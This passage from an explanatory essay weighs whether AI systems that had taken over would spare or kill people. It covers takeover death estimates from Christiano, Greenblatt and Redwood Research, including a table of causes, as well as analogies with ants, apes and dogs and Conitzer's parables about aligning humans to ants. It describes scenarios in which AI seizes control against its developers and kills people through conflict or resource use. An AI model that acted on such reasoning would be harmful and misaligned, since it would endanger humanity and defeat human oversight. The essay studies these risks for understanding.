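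Greenblatt also describes cases in which slight concern would fail. An AI might never get around to acting on such a minor preference, as people and companies often don't. It might also be impatient, whereas the estimate of one part in 64 billion assumes that a galaxy reached in ten billion years is worth as much as one reached tomorrow. If the AI valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it almost 1 per cent of the value, roughly half a billion times the original estimate.

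### When AIs compete

A race between AIs would give them a different reason to avoid delay. If industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would have 6 per cent less industry than a rival that didn't. If it doubled every four months, the gap would be 16 per cent. Such a gap could decide a war, even if a month's delay made no difference to how many galaxies AIs eventually reached.

For this reason, Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely cause of mass death after an AI takeover. AIs that would otherwise spare people might seize their land or ruin their climate to keep up with one another. He also worries that fairly weak AI systems might threaten or kill large numbers of people because they had no safer way to gain control. He considers both scenarios more likely than an AI killing everyone for resources because it doesn't care about them at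 all. He thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions, with a probability closer to 50 per cent than 99.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about something resembling people, but he compared this to the way people care about nature. He said people might well redesign nature to end the suffering of wild animals if they had the power, and an AI might likewise replace humanity with an improved imitation. He added that he meant his essay only to explain why a wholly indifferent AI would be deadly.

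Greenblatt gives estimates for each cause of death, all on the assumption that AIs hostile to their developers' intentions have already taken over.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI industry | 15% | 25% chance that it kills a large share of people, including the cases where it kills everyone |
| AI that wants to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
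| The takeover itself | 5% | Kills about a quarter of people on average |

Overall, Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and the expected share of people killed at about half. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill over 99 per cent of people, and he later lowered that estimate to 20 per cent.

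The result depends heavily on his guess that an AI would have at least slight reason to keep people alive, which he puts at 85 per cent. A reader of the notes puts it at 15 per cent at most, arguing that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Both base much of their remaining hope on trade with other civilisations, though nobody has any evidence about how aliens would behave. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive, or who would trust it less if it had killed its makers.

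### The wrong kind of concern

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slight concern for people would protect them only if the AI cared about them in exactly the right way. Suppose it gave a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or its other preferences might lead it to alter people to suit its taste, as people might remove parasites from nature if they could.

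In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2024 essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggests that an AI that picked up a trillionth part of human kindness could also pick up a trillionth part of human cruelty, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies. People might then be better off if the AI didn't care about them at all. Christiano had acknowledged that an AI with such preferences could be dangerous. He argued only that complete indifference is unlikely.

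The examples in the supplement show that slight concern could go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. In many of them, an AI does something elaborate with people. Leaving people alone is simpler, and an AI might learn to do so from the many human rules against harming others. Yudkowsky and Soares give little reason to think such restraint would be rare, beyond their general view that present training methods give developers poor control over what an AI wants.

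Reviewers of the book mostly disputed other steps in its argument. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts that a superintelligence pursuing almost any large project would kill people as a side effect, for example through waste heat or by making sure that nobody built another AI. But she says the book barely defends its assumption that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own, since companies might instead build something that answers questions brilliantly and has no further goals. Reading the book did not resolve her uncertainty about whether developers could shape what an AI wants. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

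*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that nobody could prove predictions of AI doom wrong. Hopeful predictions are also hard to disprove. On Christiano's figures, humanity could survive if an AI cared enough to use a billionth of its resources to save us. But developers judge an AI by how it behaves in tests, and a preference that weak would almost never change its behavior.

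## What the survival of ants beside humans shows

Many people who expect humanity to be safe beside a superintelligence base this on the survival of ants rather than on a calculation of how little sunlight the superintelligence would have to give up. Ants live almost everywhere, even though people are far cleverer and could destroy any colony they chose.

People use the comparison with ants to make three arguments. Optimists say that ants survive because people have no reason to get rid of them. Pessimists answer that builders dig up the nests on a site without considering the ants, and would do so even if they liked them. Other critics say that people never trade with ants, so a superintelligence would not trade with people. Each argument is fairly accurate about ants, but depends on conditions that might not hold between people and AI.

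### How many ants there are

Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimated that about 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million per person. Their bodies contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, which is more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as all people.

The team gathered 489 published studies. They estimated the number of ants on the ground by using counts from leaf litter to work out an average density for each type of vegetation, then multiplying it by the area that vegetation covers. This gave 3 quadrillion. The other 17 quadrillion live in trees or stay inside their nests, and there is much less evidence for them. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, call the new figures a great improvement, but the litter samples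 behind them cover only about 26,800 square metres, less than four football pitches. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out underground ants and northern forests.

A separate estimate of the weight of ants roughly agrees. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) found that insects, mites and similar animals in the soil have a dry weight of 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about a tenth of this. That is about 20 million tonnes of ants, close to the 25 million tonnes of dry weight that corresponds to 12 million tonnes of carbon.

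Ants as a group are doing well, but nobody knows how many there would be without people. One participant in an online debate guesses there would be twice as many.

### What building and farming do to ants

When people change the land, the total number of ants often does not fall, but the mix of species changes. On the Japanese island of Okinawa, traps caught more ants in towns and farmland than in forest, according to *Breakdown in seasonal dynamics of subtropical ant communities with land-cover change*. One of the 91 species, which cargo ships have carried around the tropics, made up nearly a fifth of the catch. *Urban tropical forest islets as hotspots of ants in general* reports a similar pattern in sacred groves, small patches of forest that people protect for religious reasons. Groves in more built-up areas had fewer native ants and more yellow crazy ants, an invasive species, but about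 as many ants overall.

The number of ant species in one place can be lower or higher after disturbance. *Direct and indirect effects of land‐use intensification on ant communities* reports that heavier mowing and grazing reduced the number in 110 plots of German grassland, although one of the three regions showed the opposite. *Resilience of ant communities* reports 19 species at undisturbed sites near Athens and 21 at disturbed ones. In *Trophic Change and Community Decline in Acrobat Ants After Rainforest Conversion*, Ehlers, Hartke and colleagues (2024) studied over 12,000 ants from the treetops of Southeast Asia and found that acrobat ants declined where farmers had made the more drastic change of replacing rainforest with cash crops.

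Species that live in only one place do worst. When a population shrinks it loses genetic variety, so researchers can reconstruct its history from the DNA of a few specimens. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025) applies this method to Fiji and finds that 79 per cent of the ant species unique to the islands have been declining since people arrived about 3,000 years ago, and faster in the past 300 years. Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026) puts the number of unique species at 88, so about 70 are in decline. The species most sensitive to disturbed habitat declined most, while ants that reached Fiji recently are spreading.

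Some other insects have fared worse. *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees* estimates that the breeding population of one Fijian bee has fallen by about 99 per cent since Europeans colonised the islands. But *Stability in the face of global decline*, a 20-year study of an ocean archipelago, found no such collapse and notes that insects are not declining consistently worldwide.

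This evidence weakens the optimists' argument because humanity is a single species, whereas there are more than 15,700 named species and subspecies of ants. Ants as a group can flourish while many of these disappear. The species that do best beside people tolerate almost any surroundings. People would be in a similar position beside AI only if they could live in whatever surroundings it made.

A species can also survive even when many of its members fare badly. A road crew can destroy every ant nest along its route without endangering the species. If AI treated people with the same indifference, humanity might survive while millions of people lost their homes and farms.

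### Why ants persist

Five things help ants to live beside people, and most of them would help people less beside AI.

| What helps ants | Ants beside people | People beside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small needs | A colony can live in a crack in the pavement | Each person relies on 0.19 hectares of cropland and 2,400 watts |
| Fast reproduction | A fire ant queen can lay over a thousand eggs a day | Even fast-growing groups take about 20 years to double |
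| Wide spread | Thousands of species, on every continent but Antarctica | One species, on every continent |
| Food nobody else wants | Dead insects, seeds, crumbs, the sugary waste of aphids | Crops need land and sunlight that could power machines |
| A shared environment | People need air, water and temperatures that also suit ants | Machines need neither breathable air nor cool summers |

An ant's small needs matter less than they seem to, because ants together eat a lot. Katja Grace (2023), a co-founder of AI Impacts, uses a figure of 2 milligrams of food per ant per day, which she took from "a random website". That may be too high for an average ant, but even at a twentieth of it, the world's ants would eat over 700 million tonnes a year, or about a quarter of the weight of the cereal harvest. People don't fight ants for this food because hardly any of it is worth collecting, but farmers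 would have tried to wipe ants out long ago if they lived on wheat.

The only advantage of ants that people fully share is being widely spread. This would protect some people from a local disaster, such as a chemical leak or a regional war over data centres, but not from a change to the whole planet, such as enough waste heat to ruin harvests everywhere.

The shared environment may be the most important item in the table. To stay alive, people would have to keep the Earth habitable for most ants too, even if they had never heard of ants. This holds for temperature, rainfall and poisons. A participant in the debate uses oxygen as the example, saying that people preserve forests because they need to breathe, but it is a poor example because the atmosphere holds so much oxygen that losing every forest would barely change the supply. Machines, however, could run in air that would kill a person,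 and might last longer in it, because oxygen and moisture corrode metal.

### Whether it is cheaper to leave things alone

The online debate began when a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked whether people would be worse off beside a superintelligence than ants are beside people. He thought the book's argument showed that people might lose their importance, but not that they would all die. He pointed out that people leave ants alone even though ants are not the most efficient use of the energy they consume.

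He gave two main reasons to expect the same from AI. A mind far above ours would probably use different resources, because it would find sources of energy people have never thought of. It would also save effort by leaving things as they are, and he saw no reason why it would pull down people's houses to use the bricks elsewhere. He added that AI in its early stages might value human bodies, since evolution has refined human senses over millions of years, and that close contact with people during its development might lead to a partnership. He accepted that AI of roughly human ability might compete with people for electricity, but thought people could negotiate with it then.

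His critics answered that nobody has evidence of a being that grows more powerful without using more resources. One called such a being "basically some kind of god". New sources of energy also rarely replace old ones. People began to burn coal, then oil and gas, but they still burn more wood than they did in 1800. A superintelligence that discovered a new energy source might likewise keep using sunlight.

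The claim about effort is more plausible, but it depends on what AI is trying to do. Leaving an ant nest alone takes no effort if nobody has plans for the site. But if someone wants to build there, digging the foundations destroys the nest, and sparing it would take more effort because the building would have to be moved. If AI industry covered much of the Earth, people would more often be in the position of ants on a building site.

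Another critic argued that better technology makes more things worth converting to other uses. People have little use for an anthill, and they can put solar panels in cheaper places. But an anthill contains carbon and silicon, which a more advanced economy might turn into computers. He also said that people's reluctance to develop wild land is fairly new, citing twentieth-century plans to clear the Amazon and plant maize.

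This critic supported his case with a calculation. He assumed that a superintelligent economy would grow by at least 33 per cent a year, and said its output would reach a dollar for every atom in the solar system in less than 300 years. The solar system has about 1.2 × 10⁵⁷ atoms, nearly all of them in the Sun, and the world's output is about $1.1 × 10¹⁴ a year. The time needed is therefore

ln(1.2 × 10⁵⁷ ÷ 1.1 × 10¹⁴) ÷ ln 1.33 ≈ 350 years.

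The small error matters less than the assumption that growth could continue at this rate for centuries. Dividing output by the number of atoms also doesn't show that anyone would want the atoms in a particular anthill. The optimist replied that better technology might equally help a wise being choose what to leave alone. Human history partly supports both sides. Richer countries have set aside more land for nature, but they have also cleared most of the land suited to farming.

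### Trading with ants

Grace thinks pessimists misunderstand why people don't trade with ants, a fact they often cite to dismiss the hope of trade with AI. Ants could do many jobs that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, guarding crops against other insects, or looking for leaks inside walls. People couldn't get these jobs done by force, and attacking a colony would yield only its dirt and a few crumbs.

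She estimates what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria:

1. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. To tempt them away from foraging, people might have to pay $5.
2. A colony of meat ants, an Australian species, takes a few weeks to strip the carcass of a small animal. If the animal weighs 1.5 kilograms and the job takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day.
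3. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams.

The ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day, compared with roughly $35 an hour for a human cleaner. Grace concludes that both sides could gain, and that the deal fails because people can't explain the job to ants or promise to pay them. The simplest deal would need hardly any language. People would only have to tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left at once, and both sides would be better off. AI and people can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not stop them from trading.

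A critic replied that communication is only one of four conditions. Ants would also have to keep their bargains and do some jobs reliably, and people would have to lack a way to do those jobs with fewer resources. He thinks the last condition would fail for people beside a superintelligence, because it could build a machine that does anything a person can do using fewer resources than the person would.

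Grace's own example illustrates his point. A robot vacuum cleaner that sells for $400 and lasts four years costs about 27 cents a day, plus a little electricity. It would undercut the ants even if they could communicate with us perfectly. Ants might still be hired to clean pipes, where robots do badly, and Grace chose the cafeteria as one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage.

Other readers objected that people can communicate with many animals but rarely trade with them. Dogs understand commands and rewards, but people own them and breed them to be obedient. Beekeepers take honey from their bees and give them cheap syrup in exchange. Enslaved people could talk to their owners but were not free to refuse a bargain. However, monkeys at a temple in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them for food, which is a kind of trade, or at least ransom.

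An AI might also decide that employing people wasn't worth the risk of sabotage, even if most of them were honest. One reader guessed that if he told intelligent ants to leave his house or die, a few would take offence and chew through his wiring. The objection is strongest for jobs that give people access to important machinery, and weaker for work whose results AI could easily inspect.

Grace accepts that people could eventually become less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, because ants can do some things humans can't, while AI might one day do everything humans can. She argues only that this could happen long after AI became powerful, and that people might keep a variety of niche jobs until then. Her argument is a good reason to reject the slogan about ants, but it doesn't show that people would earn enough to buy food.

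Some of the deals she describes would also leave people without a livelihood. An AI that wanted a valley might find it cheaper to pay the farmers to leave than to drive them out. They would be better off than if it had used force, but they would have to buy their food, and the payment would have to last.

### What people can do that ants cannot

People can make demands of AI while it still needs them. One participant in the discussion of Grace's essay suggests that people could help AI while it is weak in return for a promise of a hundred-millionth of the universe later. People would need something the AI wanted and a way to tell whether it would keep its promise. He notes that anyone who could check an AI's intentions that well might be able to build a safe AI instead.

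People also own property, including the chips an early AI would run on. Ants have no property that people recognise, so a gardener doesn't have to buy land from them. But owning property would protect people only while someone enforced their rights.

Ants will never build a rival to humanity, but people could build a second superintelligence, as Nate Soares warns, and that ability makes them less safe.

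People can influence what AI wants, whereas ants had no part in forming human motives, and this is the greatest difference in people's favour. Developers choose what to train an AI on and which behaviour to reward, and they can test it before release. How well this works is uncertain, and even an AI that sincerely tried to help might not understand help as people do.

### Seven ways to serve an ant

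Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, explores this last problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* "Aligning" an AI means getting it to act as people want. Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans. He assumes the method worked and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of the humans it produced.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear any anteater that comes near. When the ants begin to die of a disease, the humans carry on with their duties, because nobody gave them a reason to study medicine. In the second, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the nests. The anteaters eat some ants before the spears land. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms in advance, because they can't understand what a farm is.

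The next three memoirs are about a deadly fungus. One group of humans has learned enough biology to identify it but still does only the tasks that ants recognise. A second group is allowed to inform the ants but not to act, and it can't explain infection to an ant. The third group is allowed to act only in ways that ants understand, so it steers infected ants away from the nest but can't make a fungicide. In all three cases, many colonies collapse while humans who might have saved them follow their instructions.

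The sixth group treats the Ant Hill as sacred. These humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the Ant Hill from disease, meteorites and the ageing of the Sun, but they are never allowed to alter a nest or take an ant into space. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides to send some ants away in spaceships at nearly the speed of light.

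Conitzer concludes that many current alignment methods would not be enough for an AI as far above people as people are above ants. The stories show how a rule that prevents one disaster can also prevent a rescue. For example, the ban on actions that ants can't understand rules out anteater farms but also fungicide. Because the stories are invented, they can't show how likely any of these failures is.

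The sixth memoir is much more encouraging about self-provision than the others. Its ants forage and raise their young as before, while powerful protectors keep the nests safe and otherwise leave them alone. Conitzer's main complaint is that the ants miss the chance to spread to other planets. Someone who wanted only to keep a farm might accept that arrangement.

His argument also depends on the size of the gap between human and AI intelligence. Ants can't learn what a fungus is, but people have language and can study a subject for years. If people could follow an AI's reasoning with enough help, they could object to its equivalent of an anteater farm. Conitzer doubts that people could follow it, citing quantum physics, which they still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century. But physicists use quantum physics reliably to design lasers and chips, so people can sometimes make good decisions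 about things they can't picture.

### Apes, elephants and dogs

Ants are an odd stand-in for people, because great apes are much closer relatives. Great apes also have large bodies and few young, and they need land that people can use for something else. A chimpanzee typically has one infant every five or six years. The table gives conservationists' rough estimates, made in different years and by different methods.

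| Animal | Number | Change beside people |
|---|---|---|
| Ants | 20 quadrillion | Unknown overall, with many local species in decline |
| Chimpanzees | 170,000 to 300,000 | Falling, mainly through hunting, disease and loss of forest |
| Bornean orangutans | 70,000 to 100,000 | Fell by more than 100,000 between 1999 and 2015 |
| African elephants | 415,000 in 2016 | About 1.3 million in 1979 |
| American bison | Roughly 400,000, mostly on ranches | At least 30 million before 1800, under 1,000 by the late 1880s |
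| Wolves | 200,000 to 250,000 | Gone from much of their former range |
| Dogs | At least 700 million | Descended from wolves, and far more numerous |

There are fewer than a million great apes other than humans, or less than one for every 8,000 people. Loggers seeking timber, farmers seeking land for oil palms, and hunters seeking meat reduced their numbers, though very few of these people wanted apes to die out. All wild mammals together weigh only about an eighth as much as humanity, judging by the figures that Schultheiss and colleagues cite.

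Dogs and cattle have become numerous because people find them useful. But most cattle can't leave the farm, and their owners decide when they breed and die. If humanity multiplied under these conditions, it would be well fed but no longer provide for itself.

To choose an animal for the comparison is therefore to assume the conclusion. Comparing people to ants assumes that AI will want little of what people need. Comparing them to orangutans assumes that it will want their land, and comparing them to dogs assumes that it will find them useful or pleasant to have around. People are much more like orangutans than ants in their need for land, their diet and how fast they reproduce. Unlike any other animal, people can negotiate, and they will have created the AI that surpasses them.

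Mountain gorillas show that a large, slow-breeding animal can recover if a stronger species decides to protect it. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, their number rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, thanks to rangers, vets and income from tourists. The cost was tiny compared with the world economy, which fits Paul Christiano's argument that slight concern for humans could be enough for AI to spare them. But the gorillas keep only the forest that people let them have. In the late 1960s, Rwanda cleared about 100 square kilometres of it to grow pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide.
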